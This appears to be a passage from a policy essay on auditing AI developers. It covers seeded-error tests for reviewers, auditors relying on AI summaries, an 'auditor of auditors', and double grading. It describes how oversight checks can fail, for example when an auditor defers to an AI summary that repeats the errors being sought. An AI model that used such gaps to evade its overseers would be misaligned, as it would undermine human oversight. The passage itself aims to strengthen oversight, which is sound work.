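An auditor can reduce this problem by having separate teams design the seeded errors without seeing one another's work, and by checking after each real incident whether any seeded error resembled it. Testers will still miss faults they can't imagine or recognise, so a developer shouldn't use a seeded-error score to argue that people will catch entirely new kinds of failure. Protection against those failures has to come from measures that don't depend on a reviewer noticing anything, such as limits on what the AI can access and the ability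 to undo its actions.

### Auditors who use AI

Auditors have to examine far more material than they can read, so they will probably use AI to search and summarise it. They may then defer to the AI much as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. The risk is greater if the AI is the developer's own model, because it may repeat the mistakes the auditors are looking for. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries as one way to give auditors information that is too sensitive to share directly. An auditor who sees only the summary can't check it against the original.

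Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors use AI to find and learn about material, but require the auditors to lead the meeting and justify their grades from their own understanding. A review board would look for signs that auditors rely on AI too much. These rules are sensible, but requiring auditors to understand the material doesn't establish that they understand it.

Auditors could take the same kind of test as the reviewers. Someone outside the audit team would plant false statements or altered results in a practice set of company records, then compare how many the auditors find with and without AI help. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", an independent body that would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be well placed to run these tests.

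Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which two auditors grade each contribution separately before comparing notes, and should agree at least 90% of the time. This is a reasonable check on whether the grading rules are clear. But if both auditors have read the same AI summary, they may agree because they both repeat its mistakes, so at least one of them should work from the original records.
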